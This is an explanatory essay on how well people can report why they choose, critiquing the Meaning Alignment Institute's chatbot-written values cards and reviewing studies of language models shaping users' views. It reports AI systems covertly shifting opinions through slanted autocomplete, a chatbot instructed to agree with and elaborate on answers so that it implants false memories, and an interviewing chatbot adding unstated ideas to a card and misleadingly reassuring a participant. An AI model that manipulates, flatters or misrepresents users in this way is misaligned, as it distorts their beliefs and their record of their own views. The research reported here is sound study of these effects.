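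This test is harder than Nisbett and Bellows's, because their observers saw nobody's choices. Choosers still did better than observers, with a mean correlation of 0.80 compared with about 0.63 for homes, and 0.57 compared with about 0.32 for films. They were also 24 to 35% more likely than observers to report the method correctly.

Observers approached the choosers' own accuracy for homes, even without access to the choosers' minds. Half of the choosers relied on a single attribute when choosing homes, which is easy to detect if, say, someone keeps taking the larger one. Observers had more trouble with films, where most people combined several attributes, so the choosers' own reports added more.

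The comparison may exaggerate the choosers' advantage, because an observer has to remember and make sense of 100 choices by a stranger, perhaps with different tastes, and could miss a clear pattern. A statistical program given only the choices would detect much more, and the researchers in effect used one to calculate the fitted weights. The choosers' advantage therefore shows that they knew more than a motivated outsider could work out in one sitting, but not that the choices lacked the information.

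### What experts expected and what people believe about themselves

Morris and colleagues also asked decision scientists to predict the results for homes. They recruited 170 through the conference and mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, then excluded 23 who had already heard of the experiment. On average, the other 147 predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, about half the actual correlations of 0.80 and 0.86. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three people. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average. But the experts were almost exactly right in predicting that 36% of people would report all their shortcuts correctly.

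The experts' low forecasts for weights were reasonable given earlier research. Cash and Oppenheimer cite a typical range of 0.40 to 0.70 for correlations between weights measured in different ways, and their own results average close to the experts' prediction. The experts may have underestimated how well people can report their weights, or they may not have foreseen that better measurement and a simpler task would produce higher correlations.

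Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from near-perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether other measures predicted it, including a questionnaire on self-reflection and insight, an attention test, a reasoning test and experience of choosing homes or films. None did after correction for multiple comparisons. Together, how well people understood the questions, which method they used and how well the model fitted their choices explained at most about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

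People who consider themselves insightful were not detectably better at reporting how they had chosen. Part of the reason may be that a correlation based on nine attributes is an imprecise measure of one person's accuracy, and random error in it could obscure a link with self-rated insight. Testing the same people twice would show whether some of them are consistently accurate. Until then, interviewers have no good way to use a person's confidence in their own insight to judge how far to trust the weights they report.

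### Whether the choosers were introspecting

Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is a plausible source of the choosers' advantage, but say their studies don't establish it. Choosers could instead have relied on private knowledge of their tastes, as Hanna would if she knew from years of renting that she can't stand traffic noise.

The researchers give three reasons to doubt that such knowledge explains the whole advantage. Observers who resembled the chooser in age, gender and other characteristics were no more accurate than other observers. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their own weights. And choosing from a table of nine attributes is unlike anything most people have done, so old memories should help little.

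These reasons have some merit, but none is decisive. Two women of 46 can have opposite feelings about traffic, so an observer who resembles the chooser may still not know the chooser's tastes. Living in one flat can be enough to teach someone that they hate noise. A person can apply a taste to a table as easily as to a real listing.

Participants may also have formed a plan during the task. After a few rounds, someone tired of reading nine rows might decide to go by size from then on. When they later say that they went by size, they are remembering a conscious decision that they followed 80 or 90 times. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people generally know their own plans, so an accurate report of such a plan doesn't contradict them. Plans would best explain accurate reports from people who used a single attribute. They would explain less well the accurate reports of people who gave several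 attributes different weights, since few people would plan to count the kitchen a third as much as the size.

The instruction to pay attention to how they were choosing probably encouraged such plans and made them easier to remember. It may also have led some participants to choose in a simpler way. The studies of homes and films are good evidence of what people can report under favourable conditions, but Hanna was given no such instruction when she chose her flat.

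The table also helped, because it named the same nine attributes that the final questions asked about. Participants only had to say how much the traffic had influenced them, without having to discover that it had. The study also could not catch them leaving out an influence that wasn't on the list, as the stocking shoppers left out position. The researchers shuffled the order of the rows and of the two homes so that position could not be confused with the listed attributes, and they excluded anyone who chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to remove people who were clicking without reading, but it means we can learn little from the results about influences like the sunshine at Hanna's second viewing, which nobody would have put in a table.

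Low stakes could have affected the results in either direction. Choosing an imaginary home 100 times may lead people to use simple rules that are easy to report, but people may also pay less attention when nothing depends on the outcome. The film study had slightly higher stakes, and its participants reported their weights less accurately, but it differed from the other studies in too many ways to isolate the effect of stakes. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights people use in such a task may differ from those they would use in a real search. If so, a participant could report the task weights perfectly without describing how they would choose a real home.

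All these figures measure people's accuracy against the fitted model, which may itself be wrong. The model assumes that each person's method and weights stayed constant, and that the importance of one attribute did not depend on another. Morris and colleagues found no sign that participants strongly violated these assumptions. They argue that any remaining errors in the model would make people look less accurate than they are, so their figures are a minimum. That is true of random errors, but a person's report can also be wrong in the same way as the model, which would make the person look more accurate. Suppose Hanna rules out any flat above a certain rent and otherwise ignores rent. The model would express this as a moderate weight for rent, and Hanna might well choose a moderate number too if she could only answer on a scale. The numbers would agree, but anyone relying on them would expect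 her to go slightly above her limit for a much quieter flat, when she would refuse.

### Food, flatmates and practice in introspection

A newer study of food choices found much less self-knowledge. In the undergraduate thesis *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% of them ranked first the attribute that had counted most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. The analysis could not assign 53.8% of participants to any systematic strategy.

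People may know less about why they choose foods, but 27 choices are also few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed many more, so they used 100. If the analysis often picks the wrong top attribute, it will count people who name the right one as mistaken. The large share of people with no identifiable strategy suggests that the choices did not provide enough information, though the share would also be high if people chose foods inconsistently.

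Researchers have studied similar questions in language models. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and two colleagues report that the models can describe complex internal processes that drive their decisions. They build on a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained for the task predicted their own answers better than other models could. That experiment resembles an observer comparison. These results don't settle how people know about their choices, but research on both people and models tests whether self-knowledge is more accurate than an outsider's predictions.

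Morris and colleagues name social choices as an important test of people's self-reports. Someone may prefer not to know that a bias influenced them, or may know and not want to admit it. Suppose Hanna needs a flatmate and chooses between pairs of applicants described by tidiness, working hours and nationality. If nationality affects her choices, she has a reason to report a weight of zero for it that she doesn't have when rating kitchens. An observer of her choices has less reason to spare her feelings and might report that weight more accurately than she does, even if they report the others less accurately. Observers could also be more accurate about some weights in moral choices, since most people would rather say that they considered someone's needs than that they considered what others would think.

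The researchers also propose two ways to separate introspection from other kinds of self-knowledge. One is to shift people's weights in a way they couldn't predict, for example with subtle visual cues, and see whether they report the change. Someone who relied on knowledge of their usual tastes would report the old weights. The other is to guide people to attend to their thinking as they choose. If this made their reports more accurate without making them better at guessing other people's weights, introspection would be the most likely explanation.

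In the second test, people who watch themselves choose may adopt simpler rules, which are easier to report. A researcher would have to check whether the trained group relied on single attributes more often than an untrained group did. If so, the training might have improved the match between reports and choices by changing how people chose.

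## Values cards written by a chatbot from interviews

Morris and colleagues gave people a list of attributes to rate, but an interviewer who asks what someone attends to in important life choices has no such list. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose that a chatbot conduct these interviews and summarise each one on a values card. They developed the method at the Meaning Alignment Institute with funding from OpenAI.

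Developers who want a language model to act on human values need those values in a form they can train it on. When members of the public propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, the results include "The AI should be fun", which gives a model little guidance. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted more specific descriptions of values that people would still recognise as their own.

### Values as things to attend to

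The values cards are based on the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

An attentional policy is a criterion a person pays attention to when making a choice. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord and colleagues call a policy constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive policies that a person often uses together in the same kind of choice. A values card lists these policies under a title and a short summary. In a talk with the same name as the paper, Klingefjord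 tells the audience to ignore the card's title and summary, which are generated and "not super important".

The institute prefers lists to single words because one word, such as "honesty", can cover several values. One person trying to be honest attends to doubts about their evidence, another to how a listener might misread them, and a third to whether the words feel right in their body as they speak. Under the institute's definition, these are three different values, and each gets its own card.

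The definition makes every card incomplete by design. If Hanna, the flat-hunter, thinks about rent more than anything else but sees it only as a constraint, rent won't appear on her card. The card also doesn't show how much each value matters to her, so it can't be used to predict whether she will take a quieter flat or one with better light.

The move from Taylor's definition to the institute's raises a more serious difficulty. Taylor's criteria are used in choosing, so a person who names one is reporting a cause of their choice. An attentional policy is something a person pays attention to, and people can attend to things that have no effect on what they choose. Klingefjord and colleagues connect the two through theories of sequential search, in which a person makes a series of small decisions, each time using some criterion to accept or reject an option. This account fits someone who goes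 through listings and discards every flat on a main road, but it fits less well when someone thinks about traffic all evening and then chooses a flat for its sunny kitchen.

### From an opening question to a card

In the trial, participants picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. The hypothetical users were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the 6 January rioters had used. The interviewing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, asked what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

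People usually answer such a question with a rule, a goal or a slogan. The chatbot then has four strategies for finding out what they attend to. Suppose a participant, Hanna, gets a scenario in which the user is choosing between two flats, and she says that ChatGPT should recommend the quiet one.

| Strategy | When the chatbot uses it | What it might ask Hanna |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually at the start | What do you pay attention to when you look for a quiet home? |
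| Underlying good | After a slogan or a rule | What good thing does a quiet home make possible? |
| Personal history | If she can't answer | When did you last choose quiet, and what did you pay attention to then? |
| Role models | If she can't think of a story | Whom do you admire for living this way, and what would they pay attention to? |

Hanna has to generalise to answer the question about similar choices, and give a justification to answer the one about the underlying good. For the question about a role model, she has to describe what someone else attends to, which she can only infer. Only the question about her history could lead her back to a particular choice, and the chatbot uses it only as a fallback. A micro-phenomenological interviewer would begin with that choice and steer her away from giving reasons.

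Next, the chatbot has to check that the policies are constitutive. Quiet belongs on Hanna's card if she thinks that hearing the street settle in the evening is part of a good life, but it is instrumental if she wants it only to sleep before early shifts. She may well feel both. The check depends on her explanation of why she cares about quiet, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect her to base that explanation on her ideas about why people in general like quiet.

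A separate prompt then turns the policies into a card. Before the participant sees it, software looks for existing cards with similar lists of policies, and a language model judges whether any of them expresses the same value. Two cards match only if people following either list would attend to exactly the same things, and the person behind each card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead of their own and says how well it represents them. Otherwise the new card joins the collection. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied.

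This merging may have affected most participants. About 485 of the 500 reached a card, and the final collection contained 85 cards. If those are all the cards that remained after merging, at least 400 people, or about four in five, got a card that the chatbot had written from someone else's interview. The people sharing a card, nearly six on average, are unlikely to have all attended to exactly the same things, particularly if honesty alone divides into three values.

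### The "Religious Adherence" interview

Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full. They chose the participant whose first answer about abortion their software had rated the most ideological, so the interview is a hard case and may not be typical.

The participant said the girl should do what Jesus would want and not commit murder. The chatbot asked for a personal story about a decision based on these values, and she quoted a commandment. It then asked for a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She remembered a time at college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she was already a Christian but "would have gotten an abortion" because she was more concerned about herself.

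That is the only episode in the interview. It doesn't include a completed choice, and in it she would have acted against the value the card attributes to her.

The chatbot then asked what she pays attention to when she thinks about that time, rather than what she paid attention to at the time. She answered the question as asked, saying that she notices how much she has changed. After another question she said that she thinks of how others would feel, that she had been scared and worried, and that she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. The chatbot summarised this by saying that when she makes decisions, she pays attention to her fear and worry, considers other people's feelings and reflects on the full outcomes, even though she regretted not having done the last of these.

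She brought up the Bible herself as a source of guidance. But her statement that consulting it made her more confident and more aligned with her values is weak evidence by Ericsson and Simon's ranking, because she was agreeing with a question that had suggested both.

The chatbot then presented this card:

| On the card | Closest words from the participant | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Title: "Religious Adherence" | She talks about her faith, Jesus and the Bible | Added as a label |
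| Summary: ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs | "Do what Jesus would want you to do" | Paraphrased, and widened from Christianity to any religion |
| "SITUATIONS where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions" | When Christians don't know what to do, the Bible tells them | Paraphrased and widened |
| "FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles" | None. The feelings she mentions are fear, worry and confidence | Added |
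| "ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs" | Reading the Bible keeps Christians "on the right path" | Paraphrased and widened. The chatbot was the first to talk of aligning actions with religion |
| "CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs" | "You would be committing murder" | Loosely paraphrased |

None of the four policies is in her own words. The card leaves out the Bible, the sacredness of life and her concern for how others would feel, which is the interview's clearest statement of what she attends to. Klingefjord and colleagues write that attentional policies are never "nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid", but telling a model to look for actions that align with a user's beliefs doesn't specify which actions those are.

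When the chatbot asked whether the card was accurate, she said "Yes exactly", as long as the person was a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. This was misleading, because the procedure is meant to collect values for a model that many people will use. The chatbot asked whether she was now satisfied with the card, and she said no. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends there, without a revised card. The printed card doesn't include her condition.

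Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success, writing that the process "manages to gather" the participant's constitutive policies. The card correctly shows that her religion matters to her, but her first answer had already made that clear. Klingefjord and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4 invented the added line about loyalty and blessing or the software found a match and the line came from another participant's card.

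### From one episode to a general policy

Suppose Hanna's interview goes better than this one, and she describes the evening at her kitchen table when she decided on the smaller flat. The chatbot writes a card with the policy "SIGNS that a home will let me rest". There are still several ways for it to be wrong:

1. Hanna has to remember what she attended to, and may confabulate where her memory fails.
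2. She has to distinguish what she noticed, such as the noise, from what affected her choice.
3. The chatbot has to generalise. By the institute's definition, people often use the policies in a value together, and one evening can't show that Hanna often does anything. The four strategies don't include asking for a second episode, or for one in which she chose differently.
4. The check for instrumental criteria may remove something important to her or keep something that isn't.
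5. In choosing the words, the model may make a policy broader or add one. "Rest" covers more than a street without traffic.
6. The software may replace her card with one about "peaceful surroundings", which she accepts because it is close enough.
7. The finished card tells a chatbot what to consider when it advises other people. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a person in the same situation, for example in therapy.

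When Hanna reads the card, she can readily object to wrong wording, as the participant in the abortion interview did. She is much less able to correct a mistake about what changed her choice, because she would check the card against the same memory and beliefs about herself that produced it.

### Whether people can describe a value they have not lived by

Klingefjord and colleagues argue for trusting the cards anyway. They say that people become familiar with a value's path of attention only by acting on that value regularly. A rousing speech can get someone to repeat a slogan but can't easily teach them what to look for. Values in this format should therefore be "somewhat more difficult to fabricate". They limit this claim to well-meaning participants and leave protection against malicious ones to later work.

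This has some merit. Suppose a nurse who has often given families bad news says she watches whether a relative has sat down yet. Few people who had never given such news would think of that, so if she mentions it without prompting, it is fairly good evidence that she has had the experience.

But this supports what the participant says, whereas GPT-4 writes the card. A participant can say "faith" and get back a list of situations, feelings, actions and consequences without having described a path of attention. GPT-4 can write such lists without having lived by the values, and routinely does so in a later part of the procedure, when it explains how someone's policies changed as they moved from one value to another. Asking about role models also invites participants to describe a value they admire in someone else but may never have practised.

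Ericsson and Simon's account of practised skills implies that familiarity can make it harder for people to describe what they attend to. A nurse with thirty years' experience may know when to begin speaking but be unable to explain how, while a student nurse who learned a checklist last month can recite all of it. An interview that relies on fluent descriptions could therefore produce a more convincing card for the student.

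To support the argument, Klingefjord and colleagues would have to show that people who have lived by a value describe it in ways that others can't. Their trial didn't compare the two groups. They report that participants who began with ideological answers felt as well represented as everyone else, and they take this as a sign that the chatbot had found the values behind those answers. But the same result would appear if people of all opinions tend to accept a sympathetic summary.

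An earlier account of the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023; DFT stands for Democratic Fine-Tuning, the project's name at the time), says in a note that some rules have no underlying value. In those cases, the chatbot "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". It can therefore produce a card even when the person's original answer didn't rest on a value.

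### What the trial measured

The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes over the whole procedure. These are the results that bear on the cards:

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 97% reached a values card | Whether the interview produced a card |
| 89.1% felt well represented by the process | Participants' opinion in a survey afterwards |
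| 95% felt that their merged card represented them well | Participants' opinion of a card they were shown |
| 89% thought their value's final position was fair | Participants' opinion after seeing it beside one value that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise |
| 71% said the process clarified their thinking | Participants' opinion of its effect on them |

The 97% counts completed interviews, and the other figures measure what participants thought of the cards and the process. The 89.1% and the 95% measure endorsement, which is a person's agreement that a statement they are shown expresses what they care about. Klingefjord and colleagues do not compare any card with the participant's later choices or with a record of earlier ones.

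Measuring endorsement makes sense if the goal is a process that people regard as legitimate, which was one of the trial's main goals. A card that its owner rejects is also probably a bad card. Acceptance is weaker evidence that a card is good, because many people in the choice blindness experiments accepted survey answers that were the reverse of their own. The paper also quotes a survey question that covers more than the card, namely whether the values people "submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about.

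Participants each judged only one card, so the 95% can't show whether they would have accepted a different card just as readily. In *AI and My Values* (2026), by contrast, participants compared charts of their values, including one based on their own questionnaire answers and one that a language model had inferred from their chats, before learning which was which.

The 71% who said the process clarified their thinking may have discovered what they already cared about, or they may have changed their minds during the interview. Either could be welcome in a project about moral learning, but a card that reflects a new opinion doesn't show what the person attended to in past choices. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that in an experiment with 200 Americans, discussing a dilemma with a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns, even though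 the model's instructions named no values and barred it from advocating any.

Participants also saw a mixture of cards from their own scenario and the two others, and selected those they thought would be wise to apply in theirs. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. But if a card about homework or rioters seems as relevant to a girl considering an abortion as a card from an interview about her, it may be too general to show much about what anyone attends to. The result doesn't settle whether the cards are too general, because the software had picked ones that resembled the participant's own.

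For comparison, the researchers ran two studies of 300 people each on Pol.is, a platform where users vote on one another's comments. Participants rated the card process higher on every relevant question. The two processes differ in too many ways to attribute the higher ratings to attentional policies, since people may simply enjoy a chatbot that asks about them. A commenter on *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether they had data on the effects of varying the process. An experiment that kept the interview but summarised it in ordinary prose would help to answer that.

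### Stories that compare values

Moral Graph Elicitation collects values cards through chatbot interviews, then uses them to ask participants which values are wiser in which context. The institute defines one value as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with something else.

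To compare two values cards, participants read a short story by GPT-4 about someone who used to live by one value and now lives by the other, then say whether that person became wiser. In the published example, the values are "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", and the context is a lack of motivation. GPT-4 is prompted first for what both values were really about, then for what the person came to understand about discipline, and then for how each of the old policies changed. In the finished story, the narrator feels exhausted by routines until a chat about astronomy leads to hours of happy research.

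When most participants agree that the change was a gain in wisdom, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. These arrows, of which there were 100 in the trial, form the moral graph. A method designed for ranking web pages then finds the winning values for each context. The higher a value ranks, the more credit the method gives to any value judged wiser than it.

Klingefjord and colleagues call the method's susceptibility to model bias an obvious drawback, and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. For example, a participant asked whether the astronomer became wiser is judging a person who was miserable and is now happy. GPT-4 could as easily have written about someone who drifted between hobbies until a strict teacher helped them finish something. If participants also approved of that change, their votes would reflect the stories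 rather than the values. The paper reports no such comparison. The researchers suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations, which would at least tie the stories to something a person remembers.

The Meaning Alignment Institute reported in 2023 that of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, it had removed only two because people disagreed about the direction. That is striking agreement on divisive subjects, but persuasive stories could produce it just as well as shared wisdom could.

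Errors in a card also carry over into the graph. People who vote on "Religious Adherence" see a value that applies to every religion, which the woman in the published interview had refused to support. The winning value in that part of the graph is "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. She might have approved of it, but nothing in her interview shows that she would.

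### Evidence since the trial

In 2023 the institute pointed out that participants had evaluated only the process, since nobody had yet used a model trained on a moral graph. The 2024 paper said such a model was on the way. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the method as a case study in a broader programme for aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value, but still reports only the results of the first trial. It describes such structured approaches to values as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and lists as an open question whether values in the form of attentional policies can reliably guide AI agents in ways that users would endorse.

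Their account of the interviews is more favourable than the one transcript they published. They write that people who wanted ChatGPT to answer "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out, on reflection, to attend to things like opportunities to consult trusted mentors, or the girl's personal relationship with faith and conscience. That may be true of other participants, but the woman in that transcript, who began with almost exactly that answer, mentions neither mentors nor conscience.

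Edelman and colleagues also warn that when a statement of someone's values comes out of a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell what the person would have said unaided from what the model suggested and the person merely accepted. They direct this at projects that record values as free text, and expect a stricter format to help. The warning applies to their own method too. The format can keep slogans off a card, but readers still can't tell from it whether the participant or the chatbot thought of "loyalty and blessing".

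The Meaning Alignment Institute's newer work has moved towards the character of the models themselves. Its *Model Integrity and Character* (2026) praises the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave. That document divides honesty into seven parts, such as being calibrated and being forthright, which the institute sees as resembling attentional policies. The institute thinks a model trained on such descriptions would probably develop more coherent values, and says that more work is needed to verify the benefits of a stable character. If such training succeeded, that would be evidence that such lists are useful for instructing a model, but it wouldn't show whether a card written from Hanna's interview describes her correctly.

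## What happens when a language model drafts people's statements for them

A values card may include an idea that its owner never mentioned, as the "Religious Adherence" card did with its line about loyalty and blessing. Suppose Hanna approves a card containing the policy "MOMENTS when my home restores me". The chatbot may have given her the idea of restoration by asking whether a quiet home restores her. Or she may have talked about sleeping with the window open, and the model chose a grander word for it. She may also have approved the card because it was flattering, would suit almost anyone, or was easier to accept than to correct.

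Asking Hanna neutral questions would avoid giving her the idea, and quoting her would preserve her wording, but neither would make her more critical of the finished card. Most of the relevant experiments are about opinions on public issues or memories of a film or article, so they apply to values only by analogy.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest used an editor in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group, and that it is bad when helping the other. People could accept a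 suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or keep typing.

People who wrote with a model were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue for the model's position in their posts. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The models shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another) and the survey answers by about 0.2. This comparison is rough because a post contains several sentences, while the survey result comes from a single question. But it suggests that the posts overstated how far their writers agreed with the model's position, even after the model had influenced them.

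Few people noticed that the model's suggestions were slanted. Only 10% called them unbalanced when the model supported what they already believed, and 30% did when it contradicted them. Between a fifth and a third said that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. As with the stocking shoppers, many of the others could be right that it hadn't, because the survey result requires only about 10 in 100 people to have changed their opinion. Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only after the task, and the answers differed slightly depending on which model people had used.

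*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments that some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published in 2026. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions that favoured it. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those of people who wrote unaided. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions on topics such as the death penalty weeks before the writing task. Those who then wrote with a biased model moved towards its position, while the control group did not move.

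The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. These people are not a random sample, but in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, this group probably had a larger share of people who disagreed with the model than the control group did. That alone would have put this group further from the model's position, but it ended up closer.

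Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the tool was biased, but neither message reduced the shift in their views. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar result on a more personal subject. They had 2,610 people talk to an AI system about a real conflict in their own lives. A label warning that the system might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but didn't reliably reduce the system's influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

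In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a replay of the writing session they had just finished and asked what they had been thinking as they wrote. Many said they broke off their own train of thought to judge the sentence the model suggested. They usually kept it if they broadly agreed with it, and some kept it if it merely didn't contradict them. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". People still felt in control because they could delete what they had accepted.

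Agreeing with a sentence may be enough for an opinion piece, but not for a values card, which is meant to state what a person attends to. People can agree with a consideration that has never occurred to them. Another of the 19 mentioned suggestions "that I do agree with, but I hadn't actually thought of". If Hanna said this about a line on her card, the line might describe a value she would gladly adopt, but it would be wrong about how she chose her flat.

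Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that people wrote more about the topics the model had suggested, even when the analysis excluded the text they had accepted from it. Some of this may be because people's topics influenced the suggestions, since the model was continuing whatever they had already typed.

The researchers in these experiments deliberately made their models one-sided, which nobody did to the values-card chatbot. But even a neutral interviewer has to choose which ideas to mention. The closest evidence about values comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass*, where people's priorities shifted temporarily even though the model had instructions not to advocate any values. A model can also influence people who don't write or talk with it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI-written summary among their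 search results reported opinions closer to the summary's position than people who saw none.

### Leading questions and false memories

An interviewer who asks for a personal story can also change what the person remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent film of a shop robbery. Most then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. One group answered on a survey form and another answered to a chatbot with a fixed script. A third group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with every answer and elaborate on it. If someone answered yes to the camera question, this chatbot replied that they were correct and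 that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle.

The table shows how many of the five false details people remembered as true, on average.

| Questions after the film | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey form, so there is little sign that chatting itself is harmful. The difference came from the other chatbot's agreement and elaboration. A week later, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people who had answered no questions. But the gap in false memories between the two groups had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the group that answered no questions had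 begun to make more mistakes.

This chatbot was a worst case, since few designers would tell an interviewer to confirm everything. But chatbots often do a milder version of this when they warmly summarise an answer before asking the next question. If the summary adds something, the person has to notice and object. For example, if Hanna says she heard a tram at the first viewing and the chatbot replies that it sounds as if the noise worried her, she may then remember being worried.

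*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) used subtler false information. In the study, 180 people read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading summary produced false memories, and a misleading chatbot produced significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the researchers tested memory immediately and used material with no particular personal relevance.

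False suggestions can also change people's memories of their own lives, even if people resist such suggestions more strongly. In a combined analysis of eight studies with 423 participants, cited by Chan and colleagues, about 30% of people formed a false memory after researchers suggested an event that had never happened to them. The figure was 46% when the suggestion included information about the person, the researchers had them imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it. So interviewers who ask people to picture a past choice have good reason not to suggest what it involved.

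Answering a chatbot's simple questions soon after an event can improve memory of it. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested a chatbot that asks witnesses a series of simple questions and stores their answers. Ninety people witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered the chatbot's questions, a third answered a human interviewer's, and the rest answered none. After a week, a person interviewed them all in depth. Out of 111 details, the chatbot group correctly recalled an average of 57, the human interviewer's group 52, and the group that had answered no early questions 38. Those who had answered early questions were also slightly more accurate. People in a values interview usually don't get this benefit, because the choice they are asked about may be years old.

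### Chatbots compared with human interviewers

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained person or a chatbot about times they had needed help with their studies. The chatbot asked a fixed list of main questions and generated only the follow-ups. It asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers and got about 65% more text from the students. Answers were almost always on topic in both groups. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

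The chatbot ran on a small model that the researchers hosted themselves, and a larger model would probably do better. On the first day it repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers discarded that day's chatbot interviews and revised the system.

None of these measures shows whether the answers were true. Being asked twice as many questions gives a person more chances to remember something, but also more chances to make up an answer. The students could skip questions, and only those talking to the chatbot did, 22 times in all. This small result may be encouraging, because someone who feels free to skip a question has less reason to invent an answer.

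Guven and colleagues mention earlier arguments that chatbot interviews produce better data than open survey questions because the chatbot can follow up, but their experiment had no survey group. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) compared five interviews by a chatbot with six by people. The chatbot, however, accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, while the people accounted for 94% of the lapses in active listening. These percentages are very imprecise because there were only eleven interviews, and the technology is now two years old.

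*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviews AI voice interviewers and recommends them for sensitive topics, where people may want to look good to a human interviewer, and for interviews that depend little on follow-up questions. A values interview may well be sensitive, but it depends almost entirely on follow-up questions, because people's first answers are usually slogans.

### Wording that replaces the person's own

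A good interview can still produce a misleading card if the model's wording changes the meaning. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured how AI wording affects what readers believe about a writer. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three chat models then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

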